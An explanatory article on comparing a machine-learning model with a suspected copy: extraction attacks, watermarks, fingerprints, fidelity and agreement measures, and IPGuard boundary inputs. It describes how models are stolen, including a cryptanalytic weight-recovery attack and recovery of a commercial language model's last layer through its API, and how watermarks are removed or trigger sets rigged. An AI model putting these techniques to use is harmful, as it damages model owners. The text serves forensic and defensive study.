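# Measuring the distance between a model and a suspected copy of it

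## Victims, copies and what a distance between them can show

In disputes over ownership, model comparison measures how far one machine-learning model is from another, usually to decide whether someone made the second from the first. It is needed because copying a model avoids most of the cost of building one, which the security researcher Asokan, in *Model Stealing Attacks and Defenses*, divides into data collection, labelling, expertise and computation. A hash, a short checksum of the model file, would easily catch an exact duplicate. But Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, ruled out hashing early, because a little further training changes the weights, and therefore the checksum, while the model classifies as well as before. The comparison therefore has to measure the degree of difference between the models, as a distance does.

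The victim model is the original. A suspect model is one whose relation to the victim is in question. A control model has a known, independent origin, and people measure its distance from the victim to learn what distance to expect when a model is not a copy.

A trained neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input passes through a series of layers made of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming in by its weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The intermediate results are called activations. In a classifier, the last layer produces a score or probability for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A language model does much the same, but it scores possible next fragments of text instead of classes. Training adjusts the weights step by step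 until the outputs fit the training data. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score, with "cat" as the answer on one side and "dog" on the other. Two networks that learned from similar pictures but started from different random weights will agree on most ordinary pictures, but their boundaries will be in somewhat different places.

### How people come by a copy

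An attacker can build an imitation of a victim model without seeing its weights, just by sending it inputs and reading the answers. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) describes the usual procedure, in which the attacker collects unlabelled inputs that resemble the victim's training data, submits them to the victim, and trains a new network on the inputs and answers. This is called model extraction or model stealing, and the new network is called the surrogate model (other papers use "substitute", "student" or "imitation model"). The surrogate need not share the victim's architecture.

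Engineers openly do the same thing and call it distillation. They train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, often to get a smaller model with most of the teacher's ability. Asokan defines stealing a model as deriving it from someone else's without their consent. Comparing two models can't show whether the owner consented, because consent is a matter of people and contracts.

The other route starts with the model file itself. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) calls this direct model theft and distinguishes it from extraction. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe two real cases in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model to the sharing site Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner.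 The same year the Llama3-V team breached the licence of the openly available MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 by releasing a model derived from it without proper attribution, then withdrew their model after public scrutiny.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can alter them. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data and shifts the weights, often only slightly. Pruning deletes weights or whole units that contribute little. Distillation trains another network on the copy's outputs, and that network may keep none of the original weights. These are everyday engineering steps, but they become removal attacks when someone uses them to make an ownership mark undetectable. Boenisch relays a sensible reason to doubt the threat, which is that many published removal attacks assume an attacker with plenty of data, who would have less reason to steal a model.

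### Watermarks, fingerprints and access

A watermark is a mark that the owner deliberately puts into a model. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, put theirs in the weights. The owner keeps a secret table of numbers, called the key. To read one bit of the mark, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by the matching number in one row of the key and adds the results. A total of zero or more is a 1, and a negative total is a 0. Suppose the chosen weights are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. The key row (1, 1, −1) gives −0.4, so the bit is 0, and the row (1, −1, 2) gives 0.9, so the bit is 1. If fine-tuning moves the weights to 0.25, −0.45 and 0.05, the totals become −0.25 and 0.8, and the bits don't change.

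Uchida and colleagues embedded the mark by adding a penalty during training that pushes the totals to the correct side of zero. A network carrying 256 bits had an error rate of 7.97 per cent on a standard picture test, against 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one. The mark remained intact after they pruned 65 per cent of the parameters.

Adi and colleagues put the mark in the model's behaviour instead. The owner picks a trigger set of odd inputs, such as abstract images, assigns each a random class, and trains the model to return those classes. With 100 images and ten classes, an unrelated model should match about ten of the planted answers. A suspect that matches 95 has a trigger set accuracy of 95 per cent, which the owner could present to a judge as evidence of copying.

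A fingerprint is a trait the model already has. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical method, in which the owner constructs test inputs close to the model's decision boundary. If the victim narrowly labels a picture "dog", a lightly fine-tuned copy will probably label it "dog" too, while an independent network, whose boundary lies elsewhere, may well label it "cat". A few hundred such pictures can together provide the proof of copying that a single one can't. Because the method doesn't change the model, the owner can use it on a model that has already been released.

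Work on language models increasingly uses "fingerprints" for secret-trigger marks as well. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprinting" for both kinds of method, calling it "invasive" if the owner modified the model and "intrinsic" if not. Text watermarks, by contrast, are statistical patterns in a model's output that are used to trace the text.

What an examiner can check depends on their access to the suspected copy. With black-box access, they can only submit queries and observe the outputs, which sometimes include probabilities. White-box access, as *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, adds the parameters, the architecture, the activations and the gradients (how the output responds to small changes). The examiner's access doesn't depend on the attacker's. A thief may steal the whole model file but offer it only through a query interface, and the owner then can't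 read a watermark stored only in the weights.

White-box methods have generally been better than black-box methods at recognising derived language models. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this to outputs being more random and less stable than parameters. But *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that white-box methods developed for text models did poorly at identifying models that also handle images.

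### Imitation, mark and descent

An owner who has measured a suspect model's distance from the victim may want to know how good the imitation is, whether the watermark is gone, or whether one model derives from the other. People easily confuse these three questions.

How well a surrogate imitates its victim is measured from their outputs. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish accuracy, the share of right answers, from fidelity, the share of inputs on which the surrogate gives the victim's answer, right or wrong. (Papers on watermarking, including Uchida's, often use "fidelity" to mean that marking a model does not harm its performance.) Whether a watermark has been removed depends only on how the model responds to a test with the secret key or the trigger inputs. Whether the surrogate was derived from the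 victim depends on how it was made, and its outputs and weights are only evidence of that.

The same pair of models can get three different answers:

| Suspect model | Good imitation? | Mark detectable? | Derived from the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained independently for the same task | Often | No | No |
| Surrogate built from queries | Usually, on ordinary inputs | Often not | Yes, through the answers |
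| Copied weights, lightly fine-tuned | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Copied weights, retrained for another task | No | Perhaps in the weights | Yes |
| Trained independently, tested with a rigged trigger set | Often | Apparently | No |

An owner may not be able to identify a surrogate by its watermark. Boenisch notes that extraction does not reliably carry a watermark over, and Asokan goes further, saying that trigger watermarks planted during training cannot resist extraction. The watermark can therefore be lost even if nobody tries to remove it.

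A dishonest accuser can rig a trigger set by altering inputs so that many independent models get them wrong in the same way, then registering those inputs as a "watermark". An innocent model will then show high trigger set accuracy, as a copy would.

The absence of a watermark establishes little, as Adi and colleagues' formal definition of a successful removal shows. An attacker succeeds if the altered model is about as accurate as the unmarked original and the verification test fails to find the mark. In the formal game the attacker starts from the marked model, but outside it we can't assume that a suspected copy was derived from that model. Adi and colleagues point out that anyone with enough computation can train an accurate, unmarked model from scratch, and such a model would meet both conditions. A claim that someone removed a watermark therefore needs other evidence that the suspected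 copy came from the marked model.

### When a number is a distance

In mathematics, a distance, or metric, is a number $d(A,B)$ that meets four conditions. It is never negative, it is zero exactly when A and B are the same, and it is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, $d(A,C) \le d(A,B) + d(B,C)$, which means that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. The straight-line distance between two lists of weights, which is the square root of the summed squared differences, meets all four conditions.

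Many of the numbers used to compare models are not distances in the mathematical sense. A distance must be the same in both directions, and the distance from one point to another can't be more than the total distance through a third. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common way to compare two sets of probabilities, is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, and it fails both conditions. Let model A give "cat" and "dog" 50 per cent each, model B 90 and 10, and model C 99 and 1. The divergence from A to B is 0.51, but from B to A it is 0.37. The divergence from B to C is 0.14, so the total from A to C through B is 0.65, but the divergence directly from A to C is 1.61.

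Similarity scores are higher for models that are more alike, whereas distances are lower. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, treat the two as generally equivalent and count distances as similarity measures. Only a minority of the activation-based measures they tabulate are metrics.

A measure that is not a true metric can usually still support a verdict, which requires only a number that differs between copies and control models, and a cut-off between the two. The problem matters more in reporting and in chains of argument. A divergence can change when the two models are swapped, so the examiner has to state its direction. And if B is close to A and C is close to B, the examiner cannot, with such a measure, add the two values to bound the gap between A and C.

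The condition that distance zero means "the same" is the most troublesome, because someone has to decide what counts as the same. Klabunde and colleagues describe the usual relaxation, in which the distance is zero exactly when some transformation from an agreed set, such as reordering the units, turns one model's activations into the other's.

### Two hidden units, swapped

Let a network take one number $x$ and have two hidden units:

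$$f(x) = a_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + a_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$$

with $(w_1, w_2, a_1, a_2) = (4, -3, 1, 2)$. For $x = 1$ only the first unit is active and the output is 4. For $x = -1$ only the second is, and the output is 6. Now swap the two units, each taking its incoming and outgoing weight along, so that the list reads $(-3, 4, 2, 1)$. The outputs are the same for every $x$, since *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes such a layer as a sum over its units, and the order of a sum is arbitrary. The weights differ by 7, −7, −1 and 1, and the straight-line distance is $\sqrt{49+49+1+1} = 10$.

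Two other changes to the same network put that 10 in proportion:

| Network | Weights | Output at 1 | Output at −1 | Weight distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, −3, 1, 2) | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| One sign flipped | (4, −3, −1, 2) | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Everything erased | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Units swapped | (−3, 4, 2, 1) | 4 | 6 | 10 |

By weight distance the perfect copy is the worst of the three, well behind a network with nothing in it.

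Real networks allow far more changes to the weights that leave the outputs the same. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. With ReLU, one can also multiply a unit's incoming weight by a thousand and divide its outgoing weight by a thousand. Doing this to the first unit here moves the weights by almost 4,000 and changes no output. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many more such changes, including a continuous family in the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

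Jagielski and colleagues point out that an extraction attack can never identify the victim's weights from queries, only a large class of networks that behave identically. The raw weight distance between a surrogate and its victim is therefore a nearly worthless measure of how good the imitation is, and an evaluation should compare their outputs instead.

Comparing outputs also has limits. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing whether two networks agree on all inputs is NP-hard even with access to both sets of weights, meaning that no efficient general method is known. (The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes extracting an equivalent model as NP-hard, but the theorem is about testing whether two models are equivalent.) An examiner can only measure agreement on a sample of inputs, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that a high score may just reflect easy inputs.

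The swapped network's weights are evidence that it descends from the victim. Its outputs match the victim's, but a good surrogate's might too. It also contains the victim's four numbers in another order, and in a network with millions of weights, independent training would not produce such a match by chance. An examiner can use that evidence only after lining up the hidden units of the two networks. Uchida and colleagues allowed for reordering when they designed their watermark. They average the weights over all the filters (the units of an image network) in a layer before reading the bits, so shuffling those filters doesn't change the reading. Shuffling the filters in the previous layer still scrambles it, because that changes the order of the incoming weights.

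## Comparing the answers two models give

The simplest way to compare two classifiers is to give both the same inputs and count how often they return the same label. Let $f(x)$ be the victim's label for an input $x$, $g(x)$ the surrogate's label, and $y$ the right answer. Over $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{accuracy}(g)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=y_i],\qquad \text{fidelity}(f,g)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[g(x_i)=f(x_i)],$$

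where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Both measures need only labels from the models. Accuracy also needs the right answers, whereas an examiner can compute fidelity on inputs that nobody has labelled.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, counted disagreements instead. Their test error, $R_{\text{test}}$, is the share of test inputs on which the two models give different labels, or one minus fidelity. Their uniform error, $R_{\text{unif}}$, is the same share for inputs drawn uniformly at random from the whole input space, and it estimates how much of that space the models disagree on. They call both $1 - R_{\text{test}}$ and $1 - R_{\text{unif}}$ "extraction accuracy", which is easy to confuse with accuracy at the task.

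### A good model and a good copy

A surrogate with high fidelity to its victim must have similar accuracy. Wherever the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. A surrogate with 97 per cent fidelity is therefore within three percentage points of the victim's accuracy. But similar accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate can disagree on as many as 20 per cent of inputs, if they never err on the same one.

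Jagielski and colleagues point out that the goals of accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the victim is imperfect. A thief who wants a working product would rather have the right answer where the victim is wrong. An attacker preparing adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a model err, needs a surrogate that errs where the victim does. A surrogate can have poor fidelity because it is more accurate than the victim.

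One of their experiments shows that a stolen copy may agree with its victim only slightly more often than an independently trained model does. The victim was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. They had it label the 1.3 million pictures in the public ImageNet collection, then trained a new network on its answers. This surrogate's top-five fidelity, a looser measure of agreement based on a model's five best guesses, was 96.24 per cent. That was about one percentage point higher than the 95.11 per cent reached by a network of the same design trained on ImageNet's own labels.

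### Comparing probabilities

Labels hide how sure a model is. If both models return a probability for every class, an examiner can compare the two lists, $p$ from the victim and $q$ from the surrogate, input by input and average the results. Tramèr and colleagues used the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no class in common. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models assign to any group of classes.

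The Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier, here written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, penalises a surrogate heavily for ruling out something the victim considers possible. It is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to a class to which the victim gives any. A service that rounds its probabilities to two decimals can cause this by accident. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each list with their average, $m=(p+q)/2$:

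$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is a metric, and some fingerprinting methods compute it on adversarial inputs.

These measures can rank two surrogates in the opposite order from fidelity. Take an input on which the victim is almost undecided between two classes:

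| Victim | Surrogate | Same label? | Total variation | KL, victim to surrogate | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51%, 49% | 49%, 51% | No | 0.02 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| 51%, 49% | 99%, 1% | Yes | 0.48 | 1.57 | 0.19 |

The first surrogate imitates the victim far better, but only the second counts as a match under fidelity. All three probability measures need the full list of class probabilities. If a service returns only its top five classes, the examiner knows the total probability of the rest but not how the model divides it among them, and has to report how they estimated the missing probabilities.

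### Agreement that accuracy alone produces

Two accurate models agree on most inputs because both are usually right. Suppose the victim is 90 per cent accurate and the surrogate 88 per cent. If they are never wrong on the same input, they disagree on 10 + 12 = 22 per cent of inputs and agree on the other 78 per cent. The highest possible agreement is 98 per cent, which requires the surrogate to repeat all of the victim's errors, with the same wrong labels, and to be wrong on only another 2 per cent of inputs.

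*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), which compares language models with compressed versions of themselves, gives bounds on how often two models are both right. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the share of questions both answer correctly lies between $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ and $\min(a,b)$. For accuracies of 88 and 90 per cent, that is between 78 and 88 per cent. The models can also agree by giving the same wrong answer, on up to 10 per cent of questions.

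Now suppose the errors are independent and each model picks its wrong labels evenly from the nine available. The expected agreement is

$$0.90\times0.88+\frac{0.10\times0.12}{9}=0.792+0.0013\approx0.793.$$

So an observed agreement of 80 per cent is almost exactly what two unrelated models of this quality would produce. The usual correction measures how much of the remaining room the models have filled:

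$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed}-\text{expected}}{1-\text{expected}}.$$

The score is 0.03 for 80 per cent agreement and 0.76 for 95 per cent. Two models with different accuracies can't agree everywhere, so the maximum agreement here is 98 per cent, which gives a score of only 0.90.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that several scores share this formula, including Cohen's kappa, error consistency and its own measure, CAPA, which also uses the models' probabilities. They differ in how they calculate the expected agreement, which can greatly change the result. Cohen's kappa uses only how often each model gives each label. With ten equally common classes, the expected agreement is 10 per cent, so the uninformative 80 per cent agreement becomes a high score of 0.78. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), a study of how similarly language models answer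 in different languages, rejects Cohen's kappa for this reason and uses a score that takes accuracy into account.

Applying the accuracy-based correction to the published results of Jagielski and colleagues changes their order:

| Pair of models | Accuracies | Agreement | Expected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, low agreement | 90%, 88% | 80% | 79.3% | 0.03 |
| Worked example, high agreement | 90%, 88% | 95% | 79.3% | 0.76 |
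| Victim and surrogate, CIFAR-10 pictures, 4,000 queries | 95.75%, 93.29% | 93.99% | 89.4% | 0.44 |
| Networks retrained on the same data, Fashion-MNIST pictures | about 90% each | 93.4% | 81.1% | 0.65 |

The last two pairs have nearly the same raw agreement but very different corrected scores, and the real surrogate has the lower one. The corrected score is therefore still not a test of copying, because the correction removes only the agreement that accuracy explains. Models also share errors because some pictures are hard for all of them and some classes are easy to confuse, such as shirts and T-shirts. Independently built language models make many of the same mistakes too. The correction assumes that errors are independent and evenly spread, so it sets the expected agreement too low, and control models give a better baseline.

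A small difference in agreement rates may be due to chance if the test uses too few inputs. When two models agree on 80 per cent of 1,000 sampled inputs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a test of that size can't distinguish 80 per cent agreement from 79.3.

### How the choice of inputs changes the result

Jagielski and colleagues define fidelity relative to a stated distribution of inputs, and a fidelity figure is incomplete without one. They trained networks repeatedly on the same labelled Fashion-MNIST pictures, which show ten types of clothing, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The networks agreed on 93.4 per cent of the ordinary test pictures, but on only 67.1 per cent of adversarial examples and 60.2 per cent of images made of random pixels. Training did little to constrain their answers on the last two. Among the ordinary pictures,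 the networks agreed most often on the most typical examples of each class.

Tramèr and colleagues found a similar gap with a small neural network trained on census records. With 1,112 queries, their surrogate matched the victim on 98.17 per cent of test records but only 94.32 per cent of uniformly random ones, so it disagreed with the victim about three times as often on random records. With 11,125 queries, the figures were 99.96 and 99.99 per cent. A surrogate that has learned only the task will usually match the victim less often on random inputs than on real data, while one that has recovered the victim's function will match it closely on both.

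Two unrelated networks may agree on most random inputs because both sort nearly all noise into one class. If each labels 95 per cent of random images "bag", they will agree on at least 90 per cent of them. A correction based on accuracy doesn't help here, since noise has no right answer. Cohen's kappa did badly on the test data, but it is the better choice for random inputs because it allows for the lopsided labels.

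Data from outside the task is an intermediate case. A clothing classifier shown a bicycle must still give it a clothing label, and that label depends more on accidents of training than on what the model learned about clothing. An examiner measuring a surrogate's quality should also leave out its training queries, which already came with the victim's answers.

### Surrogates exact to many decimal places

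Some attacks solve for the victim's weights instead of training an imitation. The simplest target is logistic regression, which multiplies its $d$ inputs by weights $w$, adds a constant $\beta$, and returns the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$. Rearranged, this is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta,$$

so every answer gives one linear equation, and $d+1$ suitable answers are enough. With a single input, suppose the model returns 0.731 at $x=0$ and 0.953 at $x=1$. The left-hand side is then 1 and 3, so $\beta=1$ and $w=2$. Tramèr and colleagues extracted such models with 41 queries on average. Every tested label matched, and the total variation distance was below $10^{-9}$.

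Success of this kind calls for a stricter standard than fidelity. Two models are functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every possible input. Computers round numbers, so Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, defined an approximate form. Here $f$ and $g$ stand for the models' numerical outputs, and the models are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

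$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

The two models' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of inputs. Measuring this requires the numerical scores from which the models' labels are derived.

The attack uses the fact that a ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces. For example, the output of the unit $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-6)$ is flat until $x=2$ and then rises with slope 6. An attacker who finds the bend and measures the slope on each side learns the product of the incoming weight, 3, and the outgoing weight, 2, but not the two separately. With several inputs, the attacker can find the ratios of the incoming weights by comparing the change of slope in different directions. The attacker recovers the first layer this way, removes its effect by calculation, and moves on to the next.

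The result at $\delta=10^{-9}$ is the largest gap between the two networks' outputs on a billion random inputs. The result at $\delta=0$ is an upper bound, because it must cover every input and computing the largest gap exactly is NP-hard. One way to get a bound is to match up the units of the two networks, rescale them, and trace the effect of the remaining weight errors through the layers to the output. For a network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits, a copy made with roughly three million queries had a worst-case error of at most about $2^{-25}$, or 0.00000003.

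The earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues matched 99.98 per cent of digit labels on networks of that size, but its worst-case error by the new measure was about 34. A copy can therefore have a near-perfect fidelity score and still have large errors in the underlying numbers.

Aligning the weights can also fail when the outputs match. The outputs of some pairs of networks differed by no more than $2^{-45}$ on the billion inputs, yet the 2020 paper's procedure could not match up their units. Carlini and his co-authors therefore suspected that there are other ways to rewrite a network besides reordering and rescaling its units.

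For watermarks, a bound must hold at $\delta=0$, rather than $\delta=10^{-9}$, to cover the secret trigger images. A hundred triggers are such a small share of all possible images that a billion random inputs would almost certainly miss them. A surrogate could therefore pass the sampled test and still answer every trigger differently from the victim.

### Extraction from labels, and from language models

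The 2020 attack needed precise numerical outputs from small networks. Later work extended it to deeper networks and to models that return less information. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) recovered layers that earlier methods could not. On a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers, the best earlier attack had failed beyond the third layer, even with perfect knowledge of every previous layer.

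If the victim returns only labels, even a perfect attack can't recover its scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same label as 200 and 100, or as 7 and 6. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) therefore kept the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ measure of success but allowed a constant scale factor between the two models. The number of queries its attack needed grew exponentially with the number of units. An attack presented in 2025 removed the exponential growth, but its developers read the victim's internals to test one step on trained networks.

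Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out every step using only labels. The victim networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and were trained on pictures of digits or clothing. The attack recovered all the units except those that never or almost never switch on. The copies gave the victim's label on over 98 per cent of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs, but this doesn't measure their fidelity on real pictures. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the stricter $(\varepsilon,0)$ standard and the 2020 method of following errors through the layers.

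High agreement doesn't prove that an attacker has recovered the weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) combines partial weight recovery with training on the victim's labels, and reports weight recovery and label agreement separately. On very small synthetic victims, the surrogates matched 98.9 to 99.9 per cent of labels. The step that determines the signs of the recovered weights was less accurate without access to the victim's weights, but the final agreement stayed high. On two victims trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, agreement was only 56 and 58 per cent, although the attack had privileged access to gradients and activations.

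In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of a commercial language model, though nobody in this field has extracted a whole one. The last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for each of tens of thousands of word fragments, so the lists of scores vary in far fewer independent directions than they have entries. An attacker who collects enough lists can count these directions to find the model's internal width, and can reconstruct the layer up to an unknown linear transformation.

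To check the result, they aligned the extracted layer with the true one using the best-fitting transformation, then measured the remaining root mean square error. This error was between 0.00003 and 0.0006 on six open models, compared with 0.02 for randomly initialised weights. They also extracted the last layers of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under 20 dollars, and OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The error applies only to the extracted layer and doesn't measure how well an attacker could imitate the rest of the model.

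### How close training can get

Attackers usually have to copy a large model by training an imitation of it. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how closely an imitation can match the original by giving an existing attack, ActiveThief, the victim's architecture, initial weights, training data and optimiser settings. The imitation still reached only 94.25 per cent fidelity, meaning that its label differed from the victim's for about one input in 17.

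Randomness in training explains much of the shortfall. Jagielski and colleagues found 93.4 per cent agreement between runs with different random seeds. When they fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, leaving only small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic, agreement rose only to 93.7 per cent. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites the 93.4 per cent figure as the maximum for an attacker with full access to the training data and settings.

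These figures are upper limits for particular training methods on particular data. Xiao and colleagues themselves exceeded them with a method called MEBooster, which uses some queries to estimate good starting weights, makes the surrogate several times wider than the victim, and then trains it further on all the collected answers. MEBooster raised fidelity on CIFAR-10 from 91.35 to 98.99 per cent when added to an attack that generates its own queries, with a budget of 50 million queries. The victim and the surrogate were both 90.13 per cent accurate, so the chance-corrected score is about 0.95. Fidelity was still 98.82 per cent with a different architecture for the surrogate.

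Agreement of 99 per cent therefore doesn't prove that a suspect contains the victim's actual weights. A surrogate whose maker knew all the training details could still agree with the victim only 94 per cent of the time.

### Reporting an attack, and predicting one

Results like these are difficult to compare because attackers start with different advantages. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with each other. Few papers stated explicitly what the attacker knew, and in some that did, the experiments didn't match the description.

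Their recommendations start from a full description of the attacker. An evaluation should state:

- whether the attacker's data comes from the same distribution as the victim's training data, from the same subject area, from an unrelated area, or from no real source at all
- whether the victim returns labels, probabilities or explanations
- whether the surrogate has the victim's architecture, and whether it starts from weights that someone has already trained on similar data
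- how many queries the attacker makes.

Researchers can compare attacks carried out under the same conditions. Oliynyk and colleagues list accuracy, fidelity and transferability as three common measures of an attack's effectiveness. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples built to fool the surrogate that also fool the victim. Many papers that build surrogates for adversarial attacks report only transferability, and Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy and fidelity as well.

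Xiao and colleagues' results show why one measure isn't enough. On clothing pictures, MEBooster raised one attack's fidelity from 71.47 to 96.50 per cent and its transferability from 16.67 to 98.82 per cent. Without MEBooster, the surrogate gave the victim's label on most test pictures, but most adversarial pictures made to fool the surrogate did not fool the victim.

A model's owner may want to know the risk of it being copied before anyone attacks. In *MER-Inspector*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose estimating this risk from how training changes the weights. They assume a very strong attacker, who has the victim's training inputs, architecture and initial weights and can query it without limit. They approximate the victim and the copy by functions that are linear in the weights, which suits very wide networks, and derive an upper limit on the share of inputs on which the two disagree.

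The limit is the sum of three terms. One is the share of training inputs on which the surrogate favours the victim's label by no more than a chosen margin $\gamma$. Another allows for sampling error. The third measures the complexity of what the victim has learned:

$$\frac{4K\,\Delta^{\top}\Theta^{-1}\Delta}{\gamma N}\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta)}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $N$ the number of training inputs, and $\Delta$ the change in the victim's outputs during training. The matrix $\Theta$ records how similarly the outputs for each pair of inputs respond to small changes in the initial weights, and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Theta)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries. The term is large when training had to change the outputs in ways that required large changes to the initial weights, which should make the victim harder to copy faithfully.

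From this analysis Zhang and colleagues derive a score called Model Recovery Complexity, which measures the distance between the victim's weight change and the surrogate's. In the theory, both models start from the same initial weights, which avoids the reordering problem that makes raw weight distance unreliable for ordinary surrogates. They combine the score with the victim's accuracy. Accuracy separates models of clearly different quality, and the complexity score helps when models have similar accuracy. In tests on 16 architectures and five datasets, the combination was right up to 89.58 per cent of the time about which of two models was easier to extract.

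The method ranks models by risk but can't show that a particular suspect is a copy. Part of its success may also come from how Zhang and colleagues define risk, as the raw fidelity an attack can achieve, because accurate models often agree even when they are unrelated. Two unrelated ten-class models should agree on about 81 per cent of inputs if each is 90 per cent accurate, and on about 98 per cent if each is 99 per cent accurate. A more accurate victim would therefore appear easier to steal even if its answers revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

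## Choosing inputs that separate copies from independent models

Accurate models agree on most ordinary pictures whether or not one is a copy of the other, so a random sample of test inputs is poor at distinguishing copies from independent models. For example, Jagielski and colleagues' ImageNet surrogate matched its victim only about one percentage point more often than an independently trained network did.

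An examiner who can choose the inputs can tell copies from independent models much better. A clear photograph of a dog doesn't help, because every decent model labels it "dog". Fingerprinting methods therefore use inputs near the victim's decision boundary, where an independent model often gives a different answer. Inputs exactly on the boundary don't help either, because even slight fine-tuning may change the copy's answer, so the best inputs lie a short distance from it.

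### Points just across the boundary

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, find such points by solving

$$\min_x\ \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z_i(x)-Z_j(x)+k\big)+\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\max_{t\neq i,j}Z_t(x)-Z_i(x)\Big),$$

where $Z_i(x)$ is the victim's score for class $i$ before the network turns its scores into probabilities. The search starts from an input that the victim puts in class $i$ and changes it in small steps until the total reaches zero. The first term is zero once class $j$ leads class $i$ by at least $k$, and the second is zero when no third class scores higher than $i$. Suppose the victim scores a picture 8 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and $k$ is 2. The first term is then 8 − 3 + 2 = 7. The search might end at 5 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and the owner records the picture with the label "dog".

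The parameter $k$ sets how far past the boundary the point lies. Increasing $k$ raises the number of altered copies that keep the label, but also the number of unrelated models that give it.

The owner repeats the search with different starting points and classes to get $n$ inputs, then submits them to the suspect. If the suspect gives the recorded label on $m$ of them, its matching rate is $m/n$. A rate at or above a chosen threshold counts as evidence of copying. Cao and colleagues used 100 inputs and found that using 10,000 gave almost no improvement. On an ImageNet network, their search took about 76 seconds per input, compared with about 20 minutes for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

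On CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues tested 15 copies made by fine-tuning, partly retraining or pruning the victim, and 80 unrelated classifiers. Fifty of the unrelated classifiers had the victim's architecture and training data and differed only in their starting weights, which makes them demanding controls. Cao and colleagues report that the matching rate separated copies from unrelated models on CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. They did not test surrogates built from queries.

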